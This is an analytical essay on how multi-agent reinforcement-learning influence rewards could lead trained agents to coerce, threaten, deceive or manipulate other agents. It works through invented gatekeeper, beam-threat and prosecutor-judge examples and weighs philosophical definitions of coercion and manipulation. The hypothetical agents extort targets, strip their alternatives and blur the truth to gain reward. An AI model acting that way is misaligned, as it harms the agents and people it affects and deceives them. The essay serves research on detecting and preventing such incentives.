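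An influencer can be both committed and unpredictable, because the two apply to different parts of its policy. The target must be able to count on being punished for refusing, while the influencer earns its reward by varying what it demands. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls his idea that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". A policy that has finished training is bound in this sense, because it will respond to a refusal as it learned to, even when it would do better not to.

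The punishment can involve chance, as in the example. Schelling (1980) devotes separate chapters to randomised threats and to threats that leave something to chance. Imposing the fine of 50 with a one-in-ten chance, instead of every time, reduces the expected fine to 5 and the influencer's expected loss per refusal from 1 point to 0.1.

A threat that never varies earns no influence reward. Suppose the influencer has fined the target whenever it entered the orchard, and the target now stays out. The target's memory of those fines is part of z, which the calculation holds fixed when it replaces the influencer's present action with another, so the target stays out in every counterfactual. Its actual and marginal policies are therefore identical, and the influence reward is 0. The influencer may still gain environmental reward because it has the orchard to itself.

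Measuring influence one step at a time misses a standing threat because the marginal policy averages over what the influencer might do now, while the threat depends on what it did earlier and would do later. To detect the threat, a measure would have to compare the target's behaviour with its behaviour under an influencer that had never fined it. The one-step reward gives no incentive to set up a standing threat, but a low reading is also no evidence that the target is free to do as it likes. Once the influencer begins to vary its demands, it can earn reward from the target's fear.

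The example shows only that the formula would reward threats. Jaques and colleagues saw no threats in their games, and experiments are needed to find out whether trained agents learn extortion in other settings.

### Drawing the counterfactuals differently

The formula rewards erratic behaviour because it weights counterfactual actions by how often the influencer takes them. *PIMAEX* measures influence through messages, and instead draws the counterfactual messages uniformly from all those the agent could have sent but didn't, so how often the agent sends each message doesn't affect the result.

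In the gate example, this method compares opening the gate with closing it, and vice versa. If the target always followed the gate, the divergence would be infinite, because the action it takes would have zero probability in the comparison case. Suppose instead that the target goes to the food with probability 0.95 when the gate is open and 0.05 when it is shut. Every opening or closing then earns 0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.95), or 3.82 bits. An influencer that always opens the gate earns as much influence as one that varies its behaviour, and the entropy bound no longer applies.

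Changing the counterfactuals does not make the measure sensitive to the target's welfare. An influencer that always shuts the gate earns 3.82 bits per step, the same as one that always leaves it open, so it will choose between them based on its environmental reward. If it gains anything from an open gate, it will leave the gate open all the time, which is better for the target than being shut out 27 per cent of the time. If it gains anything from a shut gate, it will never open the gate, whereas under the original formula it would have opened it occasionally.

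The result also depends on what other actions are available. Suppose the influencer has ten actions, of which nine leave the gate open and one shuts it. Shutting the gate still earns 3.82 bits, while each of the other actions earns only 0.07 bits because most of the alternatives would have had the same effect on the target. The influencer can then collect 3.82 bits on every step by keeping the gate shut permanently, a policy that would earn nothing under the original formula. If nine actions left the gate shut and only one opened it, opening it would earn more. Uniform counterfactuals remove the extra reward for behaviour that is rare for the influencer, but they add one for actions whose effects are unusual among the available actions, which may include many that have no connection to the target.

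Although the uniform comparison cannot by itself favour opening the gate, *PIMAEX* also has reward terms that could, because they depend on the target's own reward or expected return.

### When targets leave, resist or learn

So far the target has had nowhere else to go. Suppose the food behind the gate is worth 1 unit, and the target can leave for good to live somewhere that provides w units per step. It will stay only if the gate is open often enough to match w. If w is 0.9, the influencer must keep the gate open at least 90 per cent of the time, and its influence reward falls from 1 bit to 0.469 bits per step. If w is 1, the influencer can earn no influence reward without driving the target away.

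Crozier and Friedberg describe a comparable change in the Catholic Church. Bishops lost much of their authority over parish priests once priests could leave the institution without being punished. The priests did not need to leave, since the possibility alone changed how they could bargain.

The influencer also has an incentive to remove the target's alternatives, so they protect the target only as long as the influencer cannot remove them. Reducing w from 0.9 to 0.5, for instance by stripping the other feeding ground, would raise its influence reward by 0.53 bits per step, or about 53 bits in total with a discount factor of 0.99.

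Emerson lists four changes that can restore balance to an unequal relationship. The weaker party can lose interest in what the stronger one controls or find another source for it. It can also give the stronger party something valuable, such as status, or join forces with others. A trained agent usually cannot lose interest, because its designer has fixed its reward. Giving the gatekeeper something valuable would work if being well fed made the target more useful to the gatekeeper, which would raise v.

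Targets could deter the influencer very effectively by acting together. Suppose v and αv/β are both 1, so that the influencer shuts the gate 27 per cent of the time. If a group of targets fires the beam in response to one closing in ten, the influencer loses 5 points per closing on average. The ratio in the formula rises from 1 to 6, and the influencer then shuts the gate on only 0.25 per cent of steps. This requires targets that have a beam, can tell who shut the gate and are willing to accept the loss from firing it.

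A single target can also resist a threat by refusing until the influencer gives up. In the earlier example, a target that obeys forever loses 1 point per step, or 100 points in total with discounting. A target that refuses loses 5 points per step for as long as the influencer keeps punishing it, so refusing is better if the influencer gives up within about 22 steps. The influencer might well do so, because it earns no influence when the target ignores its demand and loses a point with every shot. A target that will not obey under any circumstances has made a commitment of its own, and the outcome then depends on which agent adapts first.

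Jaques and colleagues argue that a speaker that sends unreliable messages will lose influence with its listener over repeated encounters, though not necessarily in a single one. The listener can do better by ignoring such a speaker. The gatekeeper's target can't do better by ignoring the gate, because the gate really does determine whether it can get food. Learning therefore makes the target follow the gate more closely, which increases the influence the gatekeeper earns by shutting it.

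## When is influence manipulation or coercion?

A gatekeeper that opens and shuts a gate at random deprives its target of half the available food and earns 1 bit of influence reward per step. Most people would object to this, but the wrong is hard to classify because the gatekeeper tells no lies and makes no demands. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed definitions of manipulation, coercion and deception that conflict in cases like this one.

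### Three routes to a target's choice

An influencer's action can affect a target's choice along three causal routes:

- action → the target's beliefs → choice
- action → the target's preferences → choice
- action → the target's options and payoffs → choice

Pointing to a hidden apple changes what the target believes, an advertisement may change what a person wants, and shutting a gate changes what the target can get. The influence reward measures all three the same way, because it depends only on how much the target's action probabilities change.

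These routes can overlap. A trained target responds only to its inputs, so a shut gate affects its choice only if the target can see or remember that the gate is shut. Shutting a gate still differs from pointing, because it changes what the target can get as well as what it sees. Influence through preferences matters less for trained agents, whose designers have usually fixed their rewards, than for people, whose tastes a recommender system may shift.

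*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo et al., 2026) defines three kinds of influence between AI agents. In persuasion, the influencer offers information, arguments or framings, and the target takes the requested action because it now prefers it. In deception, the influencer gives the target false information to reason from. In coercion, the influencer threatens and imposes penalties, and the target acts to avoid or reduce them. An AI agent can be penalized even if it feels nothing, because it has tasks to complete and tools it depends on. When agents negotiated meeting times as peers, deception reliably secured the deceiver's preferred outcome, while breakdowns in negotiation largely cancelled the gains from persuasion and coercion.

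The gatekeeper does none of these things. It offers no argument, and the target sees accurate information. It does make the target worse off, but the target cannot avoid this by complying, because the gatekeeper makes no demand. A designer who penalised only lies and threats would therefore not change the gatekeeper's incentive.

### Does coercion require a demand?

Most modern discussion of coercion starts from a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* simplifies his account to six conditions. An influencer coerces a target into not doing A if and only if:

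1. the influencer aims to keep the target from doing A;
2. it communicates a claim to the target;
3. the claim indicates that, if the target does A, the influencer will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less desirable to the target than not doing it;
4. the target finds the claim credible;
5. the target does not do A;
6. part of the target's reason is to make that consequence less likely.

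The influencer that demands "left" or "right" and sometimes fines a target that refuses meets these conditions, if a learned signal counts as a claim. The last condition is the hardest to establish for a neural network, which may not have reasons in the human sense. A designer could disable the beam and let the target keep learning. If the target then stopped obeying, that would be good evidence that it had obeyed to avoid the fine.

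The gatekeeper does not meet the first condition. It does not aim to keep the target from doing anything in particular, since it earns influence both when the target goes to the food and when the target stays away.

Other accounts do not require a demand. Kiener's *Coercion* distinguishes volitional coercion, which usually works through threats, from physical coercion, which works through force. J. R. Lucas, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held in 1966 that force is used against a man if he is prevented, despite all his efforts, from doing something he wants to do and could otherwise have done alone. A shut gate fits this description if the target could have reached the food without the gatekeeper's help.

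*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports a definition by the philosopher Allen Wood, on which coercion limits the target's acceptable choices to a single option. By this definition, an influencer that occupies one of two fruit patches coerces the target, because it leaves only one place to eat. Pointing to a hidden apple earns the same influence reward but isn't coercion, because the target can still go in either direction and learns which is better. However, the definition depends on which choices count as acceptable. A target that could tolerate a hungry day still has two choices when one patch is blocked, so it would not be coerced.

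Carroll and colleagues add that coercion leaves the target able to decide and relies on the target to choose the remaining option rationally. They suggest that this can make coercion attractive because its results are potentially more certain. The influence reward makes coercion more attractive still, since an influencer receives more reward when its target's response follows its action more closely.

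Under Nozick's fifth condition, a threat that the target defies is only attempted coercion. Most later writers agree, though some define coercion by what the coercer does, whether or not it succeeds. The influence reward also depends on success, but a designer who wants to protect targets should count failed attempts too, because a target can lose more by defying a threat than by obeying it.

### Threat or withheld favour?

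Suppose the gatekeeper now demands that the target clean the river first, and will open the gate on the next step only if it does. The target gains 1 point from the food and loses 0.3 by cleaning, so it ends up with 0.7 if it complies and 0 if it refuses. The gatekeeper might be threatening to starve the target or offering it food in exchange for work.

The wording of a proposal does not settle whether it is a threat or an offer, because both have the same logical form, in which one party will bring about some consequence if and only if the other acts in a certain way. The usual method is to compare the outcome that the recipient likes less with a baseline. The proposal is a threat if that outcome is worse than the baseline, and an offer otherwise. A robber makes a threat, because a victim who keeps her money will be harmed, which is worse than her normal situation. The seller of a holiday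 package makes an offer, because a customer who declines gets no holiday, which is her normal situation.

The baseline for the gate could be what usually happens, what the target is entitled to, or what would happen if the influencer were absent. The table applies each baseline to three invented situations. In these situations, wild food is open to everyone, and growers own their food unless they have promised it to someone else. Each number is the target's baseline payoff, which we compare with the 0 it gets by refusing.

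| Situation | Usual course | Entitlement | Influencer's absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The food is wild, and the gate has always been shut | 0: offer | 1: threat | 1: threat |
| The influencer grew the food and has opened the gate half the time | 0.5: threat | 0: offer | 0: offer |
| The influencer grew the food and promised it to the target, but has always kept the gate shut | 0: offer | 1: threat | 0: offer |

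Every pair of baselines disagrees in at least one row. The first row has the same structure as Nozick's best-known example, in which a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to spare him the next beating if he does A. This is an offer relative to the usual course of events, because the slave would have been beaten anyway, but a threat relative to what morality requires. Nozick uses whichever of the two baselines the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer the moral one, in which he isn't beaten, so the proposal counts as a threat.

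His rule gives an odd result in the second row. The target prefers the usual course, in which it gets free food half the time, so the rule counts an influencer as making a threat when it stops giving its food away and asks for work in return. A philosophy handout, *Coercion* (2026), presents a similar objection from Harry Frankfurt. A merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer.

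Michael Gorr would always let the recipient's preferences decide whether a proposal is coercive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people can want almost anything, such as free electricity, so an electricity company that cuts off customers for not paying would count as coercing them. Its *Notes to Coercion* adds that if Jones disapproves of Smith's television watching, Gorr's view implies that Smith coerces Jones by proposing to change it for a fee.

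Alan Wertheimer's test for coercion relies on entitlement. The proposal must leave a recipient who refuses worse off than she ought to be, which often means violating her rights, and she must have no reasonable choice but to give in. If the target had a second feeding ground worth 0.6, the gatekeeper would still be threatening to withhold food that the target was entitled to, but the target could reasonably refuse to clean the river, so the second condition would not be met. Wertheimer accepts that different baselines suit different questions.

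David Zimmerman's baseline is the situation the recipient would be in without special interference by the proposer. In his example, an employer offers a destitute islander a job for a pittance while preventing anyone from building a boat. The job is better than destitution but may be worse than leaving the island, so Zimmerman calls the offer coercive. The encyclopedia suggests that the ban on boats coerces the islander and that the job offer only takes advantage of the ban. By the same reasoning, the coercion in the first row comes from the gate and began before the gatekeeper demanded anything.

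The absence baseline misses the broken promise in the third row, since there would be no food without the influencer. It also permits very harsh bargains. An influencer that grows the only food could demand nearly all of the target's time in return, and the target would still be slightly better off than without the influencer. Some philosophers call this exploitation and reserve "coercion" for cases in which the stronger party created the weaker one's predicament. Joan McGregor looks at bargaining power instead of using a baseline. On her account, the stronger party coerces the weaker if the weaker party depends on it, it can affect whether some serious evil befalls the weaker party, and it takes advantage of this. The dependence condition resembles Emerson's account of power.

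The influence reward also has a baseline, the marginal policy, which depends on what the influencer usually does. An influencer can therefore make deprivation normal by imposing it consistently, which is the same weakness as in the first column of the table.

### What makes influence manipulative

Manipulation is usually contrasted with both coercion and rational persuasion. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, "unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options", but perverts the way the person decides, forms preferences or adopts goals. Of the three routes, coercion would then work through options and manipulation through beliefs and preferences.

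The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, with a major revision in March 2026) shows why this division is too neat. It sorts most accounts of manipulation into three groups. The first says manipulation bypasses or undermines reason, for example by influencing people in ways they do not notice. The second says it is a kind of trickery that leads the target into a faulty belief, desire or emotion, as when Iago makes Othello jealous. The third says it is pressure that falls short of coercion and works by making some of the target's options worse. This third view accounts for nagging and emotional blackmail, which most people would call manipulative even though they need not be hidden or involve any trick.

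If pressure counts as manipulation, manipulation differs from coercion only in degree. In the beam example, obeying loses the target 1 point. Refusing loses it 1.5 points on average if the influencer fires at 3 per cent of refusals, and 5 points if it fires at 10 per cent. The threat to fire at 10 per cent is a better candidate for coercion, which Michael Kligman and Charles Culver define by incentives so strong that no rational person could be expected to resist. A target that maximises its return obeys either threat, so the influencer earns 1 bit in both cases.

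Some philosophers have given up looking for a single definition. Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features, none of them necessary, with no sharp boundary. Anne Barnhill argues that for many practical purposes it is more useful to identify the feature that prompted a complaint about manipulation and ask whether that feature is objectionable.

Carroll and colleagues take a similar approach to AI systems and describe four elements that definitions of manipulation draw on: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An incentive exists if influencing the target would increase the system's reward in training. Intent means that the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. Covertness is the degree to which the target is unaware of how the system is trying to change it. They discuss assessing harm by comparing the outcome with what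 would have happened had the system not acted, which again raises the problem of choosing a baseline.

An agent rewarded for influence always has an incentive to influence its targets, but the other three elements need not occur together, as these invented cases show.

| Influencer's behaviour | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned to shut a visible gate half the time | Yes, if a learned policy counts as planning | The act is visible, but its purpose is not | Yes |
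| Shuts the gate by chance while exploring early in training | No | No | Yes |
| Sends a false signal that lures the target from a bare patch to a full one | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sends a false signal that lures the target away from an apple | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Carroll and colleagues include intent because of the second case. Without it, a definition would count accidents during exploration as manipulation. But researchers do not agree on how to measure intent. The paper describes a proposal by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, which is roughly that an agent intends an action if it performed the action, had alternatives, and judged none of them better. When the gate is open half the time, opening and shutting it earn the same influence reward, so by this definition a gatekeeper that cares only about influence would intend both.

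Carroll and colleagues argue that influence is persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully agrees to it, and coercion if the person knows but does not agree. The trained gatekeeper coerces its target by this test, but not by Nozick's. It could count as a manipulator instead if its hidden purpose is what matters.

In the third case the lie benefits the target. Carroll and colleagues mention a comparable example from public policy, where making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, partly because changing a default takes effort. Some would call this beneficial manipulation, and others would say it harms people by overriding their judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who uses a manipulative tactic to stop a woman from returning to an abusive partner. His action may be justified overall, but another way would still have been better.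 On this view, an agent rewarded for raising its target's return could manipulate the target for the target's own good, and the reward would not discourage the agent from lying.

Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influencing someone while disregarding whether the method reveals reasons for that person to do as the manipulator wishes. This fits the influence reward unusually well, because an agent rewarded only for influence has no incentive to care whether it reveals such reasons, even when it points to a real apple. Klenk's definition might therefore count an agent that points to a real apple as a manipulator, along with one that lies. If so, the definition describes what is wrong with the incentive but is less useful for deciding which actions to penalise.

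These accounts suggest a working definition of legitimate influence with two conditions. First, the influencer changes the target's choice through accurate information that is not misleading, or through options that leave the target no worse off than the baseline. Second, the target would accept the influence if it understood how it worked. Influence outside this definition may still be justified. For example, a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is coercing someone, at least on accounts that do not define coercion as wrong, and so is a group of targets that fines a gatekeeper for shutting them out.

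### Deception and intention in causal games

Carroll and colleagues find broad agreement that deception involves an intention to make someone believe what the deceiver believes to be false. If B stands for "believes" and I for "intends", an influencer S deceives a target T about a claim φ when

B_S(not φ) and I_S(B_T(φ)), and S acts on that intention.

S can deceive without stating the claim φ. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep another person from boarding a plane by describing real, recent crashes. If the speaker wants the listener to believe that the flight is dangerous, but does not believe it himself, he deceives the listener with true statements. The definition used by Smith and colleagues is harder to apply here because it requires false inputs, and each statement is true.

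Researchers need a model of both causes and choices before a program could check such a definition. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) provides one called a structural causal game. It is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. Some variables describe the environment, others represent each agent's payoff, and others are decisions, which have no probabilities until the agent that controls them chooses a policy.

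One can use the model to answer three kinds of question, each requiring stronger assumptions than the last. Predictive questions are about what is likely, given what someone has observed. Interventional questions are about what would happen if someone set a variable to a particular value. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a case that actually turned out otherwise, and answering them requires the exact rule by which each variable depends on its causes.

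Hammond and colleagues also represent the agents' policies as variables, so a designer can ask how the target's policy would adapt if the influencer's were different. This could reveal the standing threat that the one-step influence reward doesn't measure.

Whether influence is manipulation or coercion depends on how the agents make decisions. Hammond and colleagues often assume a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. A game may have several equilibria. In the beam example, the target could obey in one, while in another it refuses and the influencer has stopped making demands. A designer would have to check whether a conclusion holds in all of them. Studying parts of the game separately can rule out threats that an influencer would have no reason to carry out.

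*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) describes a definition of intention for these games. An agent intends an outcome if the outcome gives it sufficient reason to choose its policy over an alternative. If the outcome were guaranteed anyway, the agent would not mind choosing the alternative. One way to write this, with U for the agent's expected payoff, π for its policy, π′ for the alternative and o for the outcome, is

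U(π) > U(π′), but U(π′ | o guaranteed) ≥ U(π | o guaranteed).

The paper illustrates this with a player S that is usually strong but occasionally weak, and an opponent T that cannot tell which. S can defend or retreat, and T attacks only if S retreats, so S always defends, even when weak. If T were certain not to attack, S would choose the honest policy of retreating when weak. S therefore always defends in order to stop T from attacking.

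When S is weak, its defence also fits the definition of deception if T's decision not to attack shows that it believes S is strong. But S earns no influence reward, because it always does the same thing. If S is weak 10 per cent of the time (an invented figure), the honest policy would earn 0.469 bits per round, the same as a gate that is open on 90 per cent of steps. Honesty earns more influence reward here, but only because it makes S less predictable. S could earn a full bit by retreating at random half the time, which would give T no information about S's strength.

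The definition of intention gives a misleading result for the gatekeeper. Suppose the target's movements were guaranteed regardless of the gate. The gatekeeper would then earn no influence under any policy, so it would do no worse by leaving the gate open. By the inequality above, it therefore intended the target's movements. But the gatekeeper cared only about causing those movements, not about where the target went, and it cannot cause something that is already guaranteed. The definition suits agents that want a particular outcome, whereas the influence reward is for causing an outcome, whatever it is.

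### A minimum of freedom

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) builds on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges people's circumstances by what they are able to do and be, as well as by what they own or how satisfied they feel.

In their model, Q is the set of all the ways of living that a person could achieve with the resources, abilities and social conditions she has. Each way of living b gives her some level r(b) of each basic capability, such as bodily health, practical reason and control over her environment. A threshold θ sets the minimum for each. Her real freedom is the part of Q that meets every minimum:

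Q* = { b in Q such that r(b) ≥ θ }.

The first condition for a morally permissible interaction is that a person who had real freedom before it must still have some afterwards, which means Q* must still contain at least one way of living. The condition does not depend on what usually happens, and no gain elsewhere can make up for falling below a threshold.

Suppose the target is a person who can stay healthy if she eats on at least 30 per cent of days. A gatekeeper that feeds her on 10 per cent of days violates the condition. A gatekeeper that feeds her on half of all days earns the most influence, yet it satisfies the condition unless the uncertainty damages some other basic capability. London and Heidari say the condition is deliberately weak. An interaction that meets it can still be wrong if it restricts the life plans the person has reason to pursue.

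They also distinguish a person's considered values from her passing preferences, and hold that her agency breaks down when she bases an important choice on preferences that conflict with those values. This distinction helps in judging influence that works by changing preferences. An influencer may change a person's choice as much by reminding her of her long-term goals as by stirring up a craving, but only the craving leads her to choose against her values.

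### What a training procedure could compute

To use any of these definitions in training, a designer needs more information than the influence reward requires.

| Test | What it requires | Could training compute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than the usual course | The influencer's usual behaviour and the target's expected return | Yes, approximately |
| Worse than the influencer's absence | The target's return in a version of the game without the influencer | In a simulator, once the designer defines absence |
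| Worse than the target's entitlement | Rules about who owns or owes what | Only if the designer supplies the rules |
| Intention and deception | The influencer's payoffs and alternatives, and how both agents respond to changes | In small games |
| Covertness | What the target understands about the influence | Indirectly |
| Minimum freedom | The target's possible ways of living, and a threshold for each capability | Not at present |

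The target's baseline payoff depends on how the designer defines the gatekeeper's absence. If the designer deletes the gatekeeper from the simulation, the gate may stay open or shut, depending on the code. The baseline is 1 if the gate stays open, which makes the proposal a threat, and 0 if it stays shut, which makes the same proposal an offer. The designer must also decide whether to retrain the target without the gatekeeper, since habits it formed around the gate could reduce its return.

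The definitions in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* refer only to behaviour, so in principle a designer can apply them without interpreting a neural network's internals. The designer still has to find good alternative policies and work out how the other agent would respond to them, however. Carroll and colleagues note that some definitions of intent also need the agent's model of the world, which many trained agents do not represent in an accessible form.

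They suggest a more practical sign of intent, whether a system adapts its behaviour to maintain or increase its influence when circumstances change. To test the gatekeeper, a designer could add a second feeding ground and continue training. If the gatekeeper went to block it, that would be evidence that the original closings were not accidental. This test could work as an occasional audit, but it would be too slow to supply a reward at every step.

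Covertness is hard to measure in people, because they can be wrong about how a system works, and asking whether it influenced them may prompt them to say yes. If the target is a trained agent, a designer could train two copies, one with an extra input that reveals the influencer's reward, and compare their choices. Both copies of the gatekeeper's target would probably behave the same way, because knowing why the gate is shut does not help the target reach the food.

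## Is influence through messages safe because listeners can ignore them?

A designer would not need these tests if the means of influence ruled out harm. Jaques and colleagues warn that an agent's actions can influence others in a non-cooperative way, but they argue that messages avoid this problem because a listener can ignore any message that doesn't help it.

### How the argument works

In the message version of their experiment, each agent picks one symbol per time step, from a set of nine in the best Cleanup run and seven in the best Harvest run. The symbols have no meaning at the start of training. At the next step, every other agent receives them as inputs. The speaker is now the influencer and the listener the target, and the influence reward is the same as before except that the speaker's last symbol, m, takes the place of its action:

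c = D( p(b | m, z) ‖ p(b | z) ), summed over the listeners.

Each agent has two policies. The first moves it around the grid and learns from environmental reward alone. The second picks symbols and learns from r = αe + βc, a weighted sum of environmental reward e and influence reward c. In the best Harvest run, α was 1 and β was 4.825, so one unit of influence counted the same as about 4.8 apples.

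Economists call such messages cheap talk, because they cost nothing to send and nothing forces them to be true. A symbol cannot block a path or take an apple, so it can affect the listener only through the listener's own response. The argument then has four steps:

1. The speaker earns influence reward only if its message changes the listener's choice of action.
2. Nothing compels the listener to act on a message.
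3. The listener learns its actions from its own environmental reward alone, so it will respond to a message only if responding brings it more of that reward.
4. A message that changes the listener's action must therefore contain information that is useful to the listener.

The first step follows from the formula and the second from the design of the channel. The third holds only for a listener that has finished adapting to its current speaker. Even then, "more reward" means only more than the listener would get by ignoring this message from this speaker. The listener may still get less than it would from a truthful message, or if the speaker were absent.

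### The evidence from Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues compared these agents with others that had the same channel but learned which symbols to send from environmental reward alone. The agents with the influence reward learned faster and earned significantly more total reward as a group for most of training in both games.

A group total can hide losses to individual listeners, so the team also sampled 100 combinations of training settings and random seeds and correlated how strongly messages influenced an agent with that agent's own environmental reward. The correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest, with p < 0.001 in both. If these are ordinary linear correlations, differences in influence statistically account for about 45 per cent of the variation in individual reward in Cleanup and 12 per cent in Harvest.

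The most influenced agents earned more than the others, whereas they should have earned less if speakers had gained their influence mainly by misleading listeners. But this correlation doesn't establish that the messages caused the higher rewards. A good learning rate, for example, could produce agents that both respond to messages and pick apples efficiently, even if the messages don't help them pick. The comparison with agents that lacked the influence reward is better evidence of causation, although it concerns the group's reward and not each listener's. The correlation also doesn't imply that the most influential messages were the most useful.

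The team also found that influence was sparse. An agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10 per cent of time steps, and symbols and listeners' next actions shared much information only in those steps. Jaques and colleagues conclude that listeners attend to a speaker only when it benefits them. That may be right, but the formula produces the same pattern for any rare message. Suppose a speaker sends an alarm on 5 per cent of steps and a listener obeys every message. Each alarm earns 4.32 bits, each other message earns 0.07, and the average is 0.29. Influence is above average on only 5 per cent of steps, even though the listener obeys on all of them.

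### The prosecutor and the judge

Economists have studied how much a speaker can influence a listener who is free to ignore the message. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) considers a speaker who decides what information a listener will receive. The listener knows how the speaker chose it and updates her beliefs correctly.

In the paper's main example, a judge must convict or acquit a defendant who is guilty with probability 0.3. She gets 1 point for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, while the prosecutor gets 1 point for every conviction. He chooses what kind of investigation to run, and the law requires him to report the result honestly. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70 per cent of the time. If the investigation reveals the whole truth, she convicts 30 per cent of defendants and is always right.

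The prosecutor can do better than that. Out of 100 defendants, his best investigation gives the result "guilty" for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows this, so when she sees "guilty" she considers guilt and innocence equally likely. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume she then convicts. (If she didn't, the prosecutor could include 29 innocent defendants instead of 30.) She convicts 60 defendants, knowing that only 30 of them are guilty. She is right about 70 of the 100, the same number as with no investigation.

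The figures in the last column come from applying Jaques and colleagues' formula to Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. Kamenica and Gentzkow don't measure influence in bits themselves. Because the message always determines the verdict, the average influence reward equals the entropy of the verdict.

| Prosecutor's messages | Convictions | Correct verdicts | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% | 0 bits |
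| Full truth | 30% | 100% | 0.881 bits |
| Most convictions | 60% | 70% | 0.971 bits |
| Most influence | 50% | 80% at best | 1 bit |

A speaker rewarded only for influence would get the judge to convict half the time. It could label all 30 guilty defendants and 20 innocent ones "guilty", which would make 80 per cent of the judge's verdicts correct. It could also label 25 guilty and 25 innocent defendants "guilty", which would make only 70 per cent correct. Both schemes earn the same 1 bit, so the reward gives the speaker no reason to prefer the more accurate one.

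Rarer actions earn more, which is why the gatekeeper shut its gate half the time and why the speaker has an incentive to blur the truth. A fully truthful speaker earns 1.74 bits for each "guilty" and only 0.51 for each "innocent". The judge fares worse if guilt is rarer. If only 20 per cent of defendants are guilty, a truthful speaker earns 0.722 bits on average. The speaker earns the most, an average of 0.971 bits, by labelling every guilty defendant and an equal number of innocent ones "guilty", which leaves the judge no better off than with no message. The same happens whenever the probability of guilt is below 25 per cent.

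As the argument of Jaques and colleagues implies, the judge is never worse off with a message than without one. But the influence reward measures how closely her verdict follows the message, regardless of whether the message is true. If half of all defendants were guilty, she would act on a message that was right 51 per cent of the time, and the speaker would receive the same 1 bit of reward as for a message that was always right.

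This depends on the judge being decisive. If she instead convicts with a probability equal to her belief in the defendant's guilt, the influence reward equals the information the message gives her about guilt. Full truth still earns 0.881 bits, while the 80 per cent scheme earns 0.396 and the prosecutor's favourite earns 0.281. The incentive to obscure the truth is therefore strongest against a listener that has learned to maximise its own reward. Trained policies usually keep some randomness, and they probably respond more decisively to messages that matter more to their reward, which would give speakers some reason to be accurate.

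The example also shows that influence can correlate strongly with correct verdicts even when the most influential speaker isn't the most helpful one. Suppose one judge hears nothing, one hears the truth and one faces the speaker that maximises influence at 80 per cent accuracy. Across the three, the correlation between influence and correct verdicts is 0.68, which is close to the Cleanup figure only by coincidence.

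### When speaker and listener want different things

The prosecutor in this example cannot lie about what the investigation found. If he could, as in cheap talk, he would always send whichever message made a conviction more likely, because he wants one whatever the truth is. The judge would learn that his messages mean nothing and would acquit everyone.

Interests usually diverge less than this. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that, in equilibrium, a better-informed speaker then divides the possible truths into intervals and reports only which one contains the truth. In a standard version of the model, the truth x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants to choose an action equal to x, the speaker wants the action to be x + b, and each loses the square of the distance between the action and its ideal.

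If b is 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has two messages, one for truths below 0.3 and one for truths above. The listener responds with the midpoint of the interval, 0.15 or 0.65. When x is 0.3, the speaker's ideal action is 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so the speaker has no reason to move the boundary. The listener's average loss is 0.031, compared with 0.083 without messages and 0 with the full truth. Once b reaches 0.25, there is no informative equilibrium. More generally, Crawford and Sobel found that the listener's expected payoff rises as the two sides' preferences become more similar, if they use the most informative equilibrium.

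An influence reward can restore communication that would otherwise fail because the agents' interests diverge. Suppose the prosecutor who is free to lie values a conviction as much as 0.5 bits of influence. Saying "guilty" every time would give him no influence. If he says it 59 per cent of the time and the judge follows his messages, the two messages are equally rewarding, because the rarer "innocent" gives him enough extra influence to make up for the lost conviction. He then has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth, so up to 71 per cent of the judge's verdicts can be correct, but this is not guaranteed. If he values a conviction at more than 0.585 bits, he would have to say "guilty" so often to keep the messages equally rewarding that the judge would stop believing him. The benefit of an influence reward is consistent with what Jaques and colleagues observed, since their agents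 without one showed almost no coordination through messages.

The equilibria of Crawford and Sobel describe players who have finished adapting to each other. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) instead studied a speaker that learns by trial and error and a listener that always knows the speaker's current policy and responds optimally to it. They prove that no policy is stable when the speaker prefers higher actions than the listener does. In their simulations, the speaker used a single message for all truths above some threshold. Below that threshold, the speaker kept exaggerating and the listener kept correcting for it. The messages changed constantly but remained highly informative, and both sides did better than in the best equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's model. Diverging interests therefore need not hurt a listener that adapts faster than the speaker.

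### When listening leaves the listener worse off

A listener that is slower to learn has less protection. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) analyses a listener that learns from experience how to respond to each message. Many common learning algorithms guarantee that, over a long enough period, the listener's average payoff will almost match or exceed that of the best fixed rule for responding to messages. Ignoring every message is one fixed rule, so in the long run these listeners do at least about as well as if they had ignored the speaker.

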